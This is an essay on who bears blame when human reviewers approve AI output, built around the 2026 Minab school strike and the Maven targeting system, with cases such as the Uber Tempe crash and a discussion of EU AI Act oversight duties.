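The public physical evidence points to the United States. Eight munitions experts reviewed a video for the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) and concluded that it appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has any. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) reports evidence of a direct hit on the school and hits on 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. One stray missile would not explain that pattern. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact.

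The building had once belonged to the Guard's naval base. According to the Post's analysis of satellite images, a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, it had its own entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that anyone could have found the school online.

Counts of the dead vary. Amnesty gives 156, including 120 children, in one version of its press release and 168 in another. The Post cites Iranian state media for its figure of at least 175, and CNN cites them for a count of 168 children and 14 adults. WBHM's NPR story *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* gives at least 165. Newsweek was using 156 in late November. Totals changed as searchers identified remains, which probably explains much of the variation. Many reports call the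 Minab school a girls' school, but it also taught boys, and one father told the Post he had lost two sons there.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran had fired the missile. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although unnamed officials told several news organisations in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the country at fault. One of them told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

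### Maven and Claude

Before the war began, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its language model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance at home, and the Pentagon had responded by calling the company a risk to its supply chain. After the strike, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how far the military had relied on AI in Iran.

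The targeting system was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), drawing on a talk by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, explains that the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data on one map. Operators previously had to move this information between eight or nine separate systems by hand.

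*Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026) draws on product demonstrations, conference talks and training material to reconstruct how people use Maven. Computer-vision software picks out possible targets in images. An operator can turn a point on the map into a formal detection with three clicks, and the detection then moves across the screen through columns for the stages of the targeting process. Maven ranks the options for which unit should attack and with what weapon. An officer chooses one, and the target then goes either to another officer for approval or straight to execution, depending on the setup.

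Accounts differ on Claude's role. Baker says language models were added in late 2024, years after the core system was working. He says they summarise documents and answer questions but do not detect targets or match weapons to them. Klare says commanders use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type and rank them by importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day.

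These descriptions could all refer to the same thing. Suppose an officer asks for every naval site in southern Iran, ranked by importance, and the model returns a list of records from a database. One writer might call that answering a question, and another suggesting targets. Either way, the model would be using what somebody had already recorded about each building. None of these accounts offers evidence that Claude identified the school as a military site.

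### Seventy-two seconds

The military values Maven mainly for its speed. Baker reports that about 2,000 people worked on targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that 20 soldiers using Maven later handled the same volume in army exercises. By 2024, the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, a team of 20 has 72 seconds of staff time per decision, compared with two hours for a team of 2,000. If two of the 20 must check each target, each of them gets 36 seconds.

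Baker argues that at this pace, nobody was going to search the internet for the school. But that pace was a goal from an exercise, and US forces didn't reach it in the war. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even if only 20 people had worked on these targets around the clock, they would have had almost 29 minutes for each, and an unhurried search takes a few minutes. The real number of reviewers is not public, and they could have checked many of the targets before the war.

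The goal is better evidence of what commanders wanted from the system. More time also helps only if a reviewer has some reason to look further. The file described the building as a military facility, so a reviewer could have read it for half an hour and still approved the target, much as a Cigna doctor could approve a denial without seeing the patient's record.

### From old data to ignored warnings

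On 11 March, the New York Times reported the preliminary finding that the strike had relied on outdated data. Its anonymous sources could not yet say who had failed to verify the data, according to the Oman Observer's reprint, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Klare quotes the same article's statement that officials thought the error "unlikely to have been the result of new technology".

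The Post described the database on the same day. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps records of thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an office responsible for keeping it up to date. One unnamed source thought the office responsible for the school's record was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. The source said the volume of targets might have overwhelmed the analysts. Another source said the building had been listed as a factory.

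A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, took the argument further. Citing mostly unnamed sources, including former military officials, he wrote that the naval base would have been a "deliberate target", which planners select long in advance and military lawyers examine. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images, but his sources did not know whether anyone had.

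Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it could have compared the images or searched the web. That may be true of a system set up to do those things, but it is no reason to think that the AI in use had no part in the strike. Blaming "humans, not AI" presents the same false choice as Amazon's "user error, not AI".

*27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* gives a plausible account of how repeated human checks could have failed. The essay is by a former US intelligence officer who served in the 1999 Kosovo war, when the US mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and he calls his account speculation. In it, planners added the base to a war plan while the building was still military, and the plan then went unused for years. Analysts working through a backlog of hundreds of targets occasionally looked at new images. Leaving an existing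 assessment alone was easier than changing it, so they approved the target again at each review, which made it look better vetted than it was.

The Decoder, summarising a later Los Angeles Times article, says an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Other people reviewed the building several times without correcting its record. A further check, in which analysts verify the intelligence behind a target, is optional under US rules, and it is unclear whether Central Command ordered it.

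In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's software for preparing targets had also produced alerts to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises the story, which rests on three anonymous sources. They said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

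If the sources are right, much of the responsibility moves from the analysts who missed a change to commanders who had reason to doubt the data. It would help to know how many targets carried the same warning. The Decoder notes that in Syria in the 2010s, some US target data was 10 or 20 years old. If most of the targets in Iran had similar warnings, commanders may have learned to dismiss them, as clinicians do with repeated reminders. If only a few did, dismissing one would be much harder to excuse. Either way, a warning that a record is old doesn't show that the building is now a school.

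A later CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, explains that the military normally assesses damage in three stages, ending with a thorough study of all the relevant intelligence, usually by the DIA. Anonymous sources told Cohen that leaders had not ordered this study by early July, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes. An unnamed US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the failures went back years and needed further examination.

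### The September report

Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account in a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration. The details below are therefore second-hand and may differ from those in the review itself.

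According to this account, three failures combined. First, the intelligence was out of date, as earlier reports had said. Second, Hegseth had cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian deaths by about 90%, to fewer than 20 across the department, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Third, the order for a huge opening attack left little time to settle the targets, and staff relied on Maven to do in minutes what had taken hours. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

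The figures for the cuts are believable. Crootof (2026) says in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the previous administration had hired about 166 people for this work. If fewer than 20 remained, the department had lost at least 88% of them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use of AI in the Pentagon was also understaffed. According to a government audit, only three of its ten posts were filled in February. Nobody has linked those vacancies to the strike.

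The 2019 note may have less independent support than it seems. Erfan attributes that finding to Bloomberg as well, and The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times article mentions a request for comment from Bloomberg. The newspaper may have been carrying Bloomberg's reporting, in which case the two accounts share their sources.

In July, Trump told Fox News that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers were holding the review until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg that the review had been almost complete for months. On 26 November, O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

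### Baker's argument about attention

Baker thinks the early interest in Claude was itself harmful. He borrows the scholar Morgan Ames's idea of a "charismatic" technology, one that draws attention, money and credit to itself and away from whatever surrounds it. Critics add to this effect as much as enthusiasts do, because asking whether Claude can be trusted in war still keeps attention on Claude. Baker argues that after Minab, people debated whether a chatbot had made an error when they should have asked who had decided to speed up targeting and who had authorised the war. He says that calling the strike an AI problem gives the people who made those decisions "a place to hide".

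He also argues that speeding up targeting removes opportunities to notice when a case doesn't fit the rules. In his account, any organisation with formal rules needs people who notice such cases, but it can't easily admit this because its authority depends on seeming to follow the rules. The meetings and second looks where people often notice them therefore look like delay, and a reformer can remove them without anyone explaining what they were for. Baker's examples include the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US planners targeted fifty leaders in quick succession and killed none of them, while slower shifts under British officers avoided serious mistakes.

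The September report supports much of this. Old records and staff cuts are organisational failures, and the AI relied on was Maven, the system Baker thought people should be discussing. Erfan's summary does not mention Claude, but it describes people using software to replace hours of staff work, which is close to what Baker had suggested in March from public documents alone.

Baker's claim about attention is less well supported. He writes that "Nobody was arguing about Maven," but the Post had already described Maven, the old target database and the overloaded analysts on 11 March. NPR reported that month that Hegseth had sharply reduced the civilian-protection office, and the Daily Herald reported that senators complained about the same cuts. Baker cites a few examples of coverage that focused on Claude but does not try to measure how common it was. His essay looks for organisational causes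 mainly in Maven's design and history, and it leaves out the cuts to civilian-protection staff.

The response to the September report fits his theory better than much of the March coverage does. Erfan's article lists reliance on AI last, after old intelligence and staff cuts, but its headline is about AI. A reader who saw only the headline would not learn about the decision to leave one person on Central Command's civilian-harm team.

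### Selecting, flagging and replacing human work

The claim that AI caused the Minab strike can mean that AI selected the school, that AI failed to flag the mistake, or that reliance on AI removed human work that could have caught it, and the evidence for each is different.

There is little evidence that AI selected the school. Baker says the record that listed it as a military site had not changed since at least 2013, long before Claude existed and before the Pentagon started the Maven project in 2017. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list. Klare, however, writes that a preliminary assessment found the site on an AI-generated list that people had not adequately supervised, though he also calls AI's part in the strike unclear. Maven could have moved an old target to the top of the first day's list, which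 would make it a cause of the strike's timing, and perhaps of the strike itself, but not the source of the error. The Post's sources said planners had added hundreds of locations in the preceding weeks, but the sources did not know whether the school was one of them.

Whether AI "failed" to flag the school depends on what Maven was supposed to do. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was feasible before the strike, but doesn't show that anyone had asked for one. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

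More worryingly, some staff apparently believed Maven already did this. They may have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance, like the students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flying task. CNN's report, however, describes alerts that did appear. These may have come from different software, or they may have covered only the age of a record while staff expected Maven to detect errors in the record's contents. If the people who expected a flag from Maven had also dismissed the alerts, it would be hard to call the problem a missing warning.

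The claim that reliance on AI replaced human checking has the most support, although all of it comes from anonymous officials. The effect of that reliance is also hard to separate from the effects of decisions that had little to do with AI. Nothing in these reports suggests that Hegseth cut the civilian-harm staff because Maven could do their job, and the deadline came from the order for a massive first day. Without Maven, the military might have hit fewer targets that day, which would have made the school safer, or it might have approved the same old list with even less checking, which would not have.

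More human work would not have guaranteed a different result either. People had reviewed the building repeatedly over the years without changing its record. Even with its full staff of ten, Central Command's civilian-harm team would have had to review about 100 of the first day's targets per person. At half an hour per target, each person would have needed 50 hours, so the team would have needed more than a week's notice or a way to identify the riskiest sites. A naval base next to a playground should have been among those sites, but reviewers would have needed a recent image to see the playground.

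The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so they may know who last opened the file, what that person saw on the screen, and whether an alert appeared. Those details would do more to establish AI's role than anything officials have leaked so far.

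## When the reviewer takes the blame

If the Pentagon names the last person who approved the school in Minab as a target, the public may blame the strike on that person. Whether they deserve the blame depends largely on how much control they had and what they knew or should have found out. Anyone whose name is on an approval can seem to have controlled the decision and to have known, or should have known, what they were approving.

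### Two minutes and a reject button

Imagine a reviewer at an insurer who has to clear 240 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. She sees a summary of each case but can't open the patient's records. One recommendation is wrong because the summary leaves out something in the records. She approves it, and the patient goes without treatment.

She could have pressed "reject", so she had control in a thin sense. But nothing on her screen distinguished this case from the others. Suppose 2% of the recommendations are wrong. If she rejected half of them at random, she would stop two or three of the day's five errors and also block about 118 correct recommendations. She would have useful control only if she could stop the bad recommendations without stopping the good ones.

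*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) goes further, holding that an operator who makes no unique contribution has no causal responsibility for the outcome, even if the organisation has formally put that person in the loop. This conflicts with the broader test that Porter and colleagues suggest, under which a required approval is a cause. The two can be reconciled, because a process can require a reviewer's signature even when her judgement could not change the result. However, a reviewer who has plenty of time and full records but never looks at them also contributes nothing, so judging both reviewers fairly requires asking what a conscientious person could have contributed in the same job.

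She has less of an excuse under the knowledge condition. She didn't know that this recommendation was wrong and had no means of finding out, but she could work out that errors would get past her at this speed. She may deserve blame for continuing to sign as if she had checked, though it would be unfair to blame her for missing the error.

Her employer meets both conditions more fully. It chose the quota, decided which records she could see, and could calculate the minutes per case as easily as she could.

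### The moral crumple zone

A human operator with limited control often absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish says this can be unintentional or deliberate.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging problem that set off the accident but kept the reactor running. Early headlines nevertheless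 blamed human error, meaning error by the operators. A presidential commission recommended better control-room design but also wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But once the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the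 sensors on this model, but not yet on this plane. French investigators described a combination of causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. Similarly, if an AI tool's terms require customers to check every output, any harmful error could count on paper as the customer's failure to check.

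A person can be in a moral crumple zone and still deserve some blame. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. Her evidence about public opinion is also fairly thin, consisting mostly of selected headlines and a documentary.

She also discusses a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than its operators. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already faulted the manufacturer. Operators are therefore most likely to be blamed in the first days after a well-publicised accident, especially if they seem to have had a chance to stop it. A recorded approval makes it look as if the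 reviewer had that chance.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

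Vasquez's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the collision. Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no activity. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

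The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a cyclist or something else, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a crash was imminent. But Uber had set it to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if doing so could only reduce the impact and not prevent it.

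Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its system would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber's supervision was just as weak. Its self-driving division had no safety department. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself and had earned a performance reward the previous quarter.

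The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board does not assign blame or legal liability, but readers can easily take "probable cause" to mean the guilty party. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticised both Uber and Vasquez.

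Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision to another county's attorney, who found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons in her letter (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that, after Uber removed the second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when", and the prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

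Vasquez had much more control than the reviewer who had two minutes per case. She had a clear view of the road and enough time to act, and she knew that Uber banned phone use. Porter and colleagues say she was certainly negligent, and the NTSB's evidence supports them. But they object to her alone carrying criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

That objection is strong because Uber also had control and knowledge. In the eleven months before the crash, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them, so it knew that operators didn't always watch the road. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's braking system on. It could probably have brought back the second operator at any time, since it had only recently stopped using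 one. The NTSB calls long distraction a "typical effect" of working with automation that rarely fails, which gave Uber more reason to guard against it.

Elish wrote about the crash before prosecutors had charged anyone, and she expected the operator to take the blame. In *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), she asked who bears the risk of technology companies' experiments. In the Tempe case, the criminal courts held Vasquez, the operator, responsible. The case is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez's own conduct explains much of what happened to her.

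### Whom people blame in experiments

Prosecutors have to consider the evidence and their chances of winning, so their choices may not reflect what most people think. But in experiments, people also put a lot of responsibility on the person working with the machine.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, in which people judged a team's harmful mistake when it was unclear who was responsible. Participants held a human more responsible when the human's teammate was an AI rather than another person. This was true even when participants imagined themselves in the team, although people generally assigned themselves less responsibility than they assigned others. The researchers attribute the added responsibility to people seeing AI as having little autonomy, which makes the human seem the more plausible culprit.

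TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes a similar result from an experiment on crashes in partly automated cars. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, comes closest to a reviewer's situation. In its two online experiments, participants read about a hospital's AI system that wrongly ranks a patient as low priority, leading to a preventable death. They rated the moral responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

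In the first experiment, 260 participants each read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, could intervene if necessary, or had no part in them once the system was running. The AI's rating was about the same in all three. Everyone's ratings were almost the same whether the nurse had to authorise decisions or could only intervene. Removing the nurse from the process changed the ratings of all three human parties. The nurse's rating changed most, by more than 1.39 standard deviations, presumably downwards. A difference that large puts the average rating in one group beyond about 92% of the ratings in the other.

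Baum and Laux think the difference between authorising and intervening is fundamental, but these participants mostly ignored it. A nurse who watches hundreds of automatic decisions and can occasionally stop one may therefore get as much blame as a nurse who approves every decision.

The second experiment had 520 participants and also varied the quality of the hospital's arrangements. In the good versions, the system responded to the reasons that the relevant people considered morally decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. The bad versions failed these requirements. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the arrangements were bad, but their view of the nurse didn't change. Both effects were small by the usual standards, although the paper calls them pronounced. They accounted for about 2% (IT staff) and 3% (board) of the variation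 in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

This result suggests that people don't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to share out. If they did, blaming the board more would have meant blaming the nurse less. It also suggests that an overloaded reviewer can't count on the public accepting bad management as a defence. But neither experiment varied how much time or information the nurse had, so participants might have been more forgiving of a nurse who had only two minutes per patient.

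### Nobody to blame, or too many people

In a moral crumple zone, someone gets blame they don't deserve, or more than they deserve, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody seems to deserve it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a machine that learns can behave in ways its makers and operators couldn't have predicted, so it would be unfair to blame them. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He argued that the programmer can't foresee what the weapon will attack, the commander doesn't control its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

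A common reply is that ordinary ideas of negligence and recklessness cover most of these cases. *In the loop, out of sync* attributes this view to Köhler and colleagues. A hospital board can know that triage software sometimes ranks very sick people too low without foreseeing a particular patient's death. If it buys the software and gives nurses no time to check the rankings, it is negligent in the same way as a hospital that doesn't maintain its ventilators. Those who argue that responsibility gaps exist accept that the gaps depend on context and that enough human control can prevent them.

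The reply is convincing for most failures of review, because an organisation that assigns someone to catch an AI's mistakes can hardly claim that those mistakes were unforeseeable. It is less convincing when everyone has taken reasonable care. Suppose the hospital tested the software properly and staffed the reviews well, and an attentive nurse still missed a freak error. Perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a patient has a very rare reaction to a well-tested drug.

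Even after blame is settled, the patient's family would still want an explanation, and someone would have to prevent the same failure from happening again. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues that AI creates no gap in culpability, or blameworthiness, but does create gaps in accountability (roughly, the duty to answer for what happened) and active responsibility (roughly, the duty to prevent future harm). Human review of AI output can easily leave both gaps. A hospital may have a complete log of approvals but nobody who can explain why the software ranked the patient as it did.

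The political scientist Dennis Thompson described the opposite difficulty, the problem of many hands, in 1980. As *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) summarises it, so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that no individual seems accountable for the result. Minab fits this well, since the analysts, the commanders and the officials who cut staff can each blame the others.

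But blame doesn't shrink when more people share it. If five officers each approve a target that any of them should have stopped, each is fully to blame for approving it. Thompson himself wanted to judge officials individually, by what they had caused and chosen. Judging individuals works less well when the harm comes from many small decisions that were each reasonable. Porter and colleagues also treat institutions as morally responsible, which helps with such cases. But blaming "the company" can spare the executive who set an impossible quota.

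Medsker and Virmani argue that people further up the chain often deserve as much blame as the operator, or more. They say developers should limit what their systems can do and describe those limits honestly, and deployers should give reviewers the power to stop those systems. They also argue that a required review step often works as a "liability shield", giving the organisation a legal defence and someone else to blame. They see the same pattern in Amazon's "user error" explanation.

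The same two conditions should apply to designers and managers as to reviewers. A developer who warned a hospital that each case needs ten minutes of review has a good defense if the hospital then allows two. The manager who chose two minutes has a much weaker defense, unless someone higher up had set both the budget and the workload.

Hospitals can learn from a failure without settling everyone's share of the blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviewing a clinical failure by tracing what information the AI was given, what it produced, how the screen displayed the output, and what the clinician understood and did. The hospital then assigns a correction wherever risk entered, such as retraining the model, adding a verification step or restricting the tool's use. The proposal calls this "blame-free but not accountability-free". Staff will probably report more under this system.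 Patients harmed by carelessness may reasonably want a separate process that considers blame.

### When a reviewer deserves blame

An employer can make a serious case against a reviewer who approves work without reading it. The reviewer accepted the job and the pay. Colleagues and customers take an approval to mean that someone has checked the work, and they act on it. The reviewer could also have reported that the workload was impossible. A manager who sees every item approved on time may not realise that anything is wrong.

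The reviewer can answer that the quota came with the job, and that anyone who refused it would soon have lost the job. The duty was also unachievable, which makes it unfair by the standards of Porter and colleagues. The reviewer might add that a replacement would have signed the same items, which hardly excuses signing them but is good evidence that the job itself was the problem.

People are to blame for accepting the role only if they knew, or should have known, that nobody could do it properly, and had a reasonable alternative. Jobs also change after people accept them. Vasquez began training when Uber still put two people in each car, and switched to working alone that October. Review queues can grow more gradually, so someone who agreed to check 24 items a day may face 240 a year later without ever having had an obvious moment to object. A well-paid doctor at Cigna could also refuse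 more easily than a contract worker who can't afford to miss a month's pay.

Suppose each item needs 20 minutes. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer can check 24 of the 240 properly and leave 216 waiting, or approve all of them. Approving them all hides the overload from managers, who would otherwise see the backlog. A reviewer who does this and lets others believe the checks took place is deceiving them, and bears some blame even if no error gets through. If the reviewer tells the manager in writing that they are only skimming the items, and the manager says to carry on, most of the blame moves to the manager. Some stays with the reviewer when lives are at stake, because an officer who knows that nobody has properly checked a target can still refuse to approve it.

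Inattention is harder to judge. An employer that relies on people to stay alert for rare errors all day shares the blame when they fail. Putting on a television show is different because the person chooses to do it. A reviewer who reads carefully but still misses a plausible error, as Grafana's reviewer may have, deserves little or no blame.

Before blaming a reviewer for missing an error, an employer should find out whether a competent, attentive person with the same time, information and authority would have caught it. The NTSB did this for the Tempe crash by working out how many seconds an attentive driver would have had. An employer could do it by planting similar errors in work given to several reviewers under the same quota. If most of them miss the errors too, the employer should look at the quota and at whoever set it.

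## What the law requires of reviewers and their organisations

An employer that examines the reviewer's quota before blaming the reviewer is probably doing more than the law requires. Laws often require human involvement when AI is used for serious decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already have such requirements, though theirs are less specific than the European Union's. The EU's rules deal mostly with the reviewer's skills and powers, and much less with the reviewer's caseload. Other laws determine who is liable when a wrong decision gets through.

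### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or police use in investigations. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Articles 14 and 26, the main provisions on oversight, place no personal duty on the reviewer unless the reviewer is also the deployer, like a doctor who runs her own practice. An employee who approves cases without reading them may still breach an employment contract or a professional code.

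The current text of *Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable the people assigned to oversight to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, notice when it malfunctions, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

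Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. The doctors in Qazi's study had taken a course that covered checking AI output, and wrong advice still misled them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer controls much of that context. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how much time the reviewer has for each case.

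Compliance is also hard to check. An inspector can press the stop button and see whether the system stops, but there is no comparable test of whether an operator "remains aware" of a bias. A training certificate shows only that the operator was once told about it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives the awareness duty as an example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle.

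The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must generally tell them so.

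### No minimum time

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. They specify a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it, but this does not prevent rushed reviews. National or EU law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

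A court could still read a time requirement into the general wording. A person with two seconds per case can hardly oversee a system "effectively", whatever their training, and "necessary support" obviously includes time. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a deployer could hire an expert and give her full authority, but too little time to use her expertise or authority.

Article 26(3) preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its own resources to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. A deployer would cite this freedom to defend its staffing, but being free to choose how to carry out the measures doesn't obviously excuse it from providing enough people. Until a court or regulator settles the point, companies can defend either view.

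Providers could limit reviewers' workloads for their own products. Article 14 lets them specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. If the instructions for a hospital's triage software required at least four minutes per patient, a nurse could review no more than 120 patients in eight hours, and a hospital that assigned her 240 would be breaking the law. However, such a limit would make a product more expensive to use than a competitor's without one, so few providers are likely to set one.

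Naito argues that Article 14 presupposes that reviewers have the capacity to examine everything they approve, regardless of volume. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose reviewer handles about three hundred proposals a day. Spending five minutes on each would take 25 hours. Article 26 does not expressly require the lender to calculate how long the reviews will take before assigning them.

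Some companies do much less than that. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have met the oversight duty. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person has time to use it. The system's logs may be better evidence. If they record when a reviewer opened and approved each case, a regulator could work out how long the reviews took.

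### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
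| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

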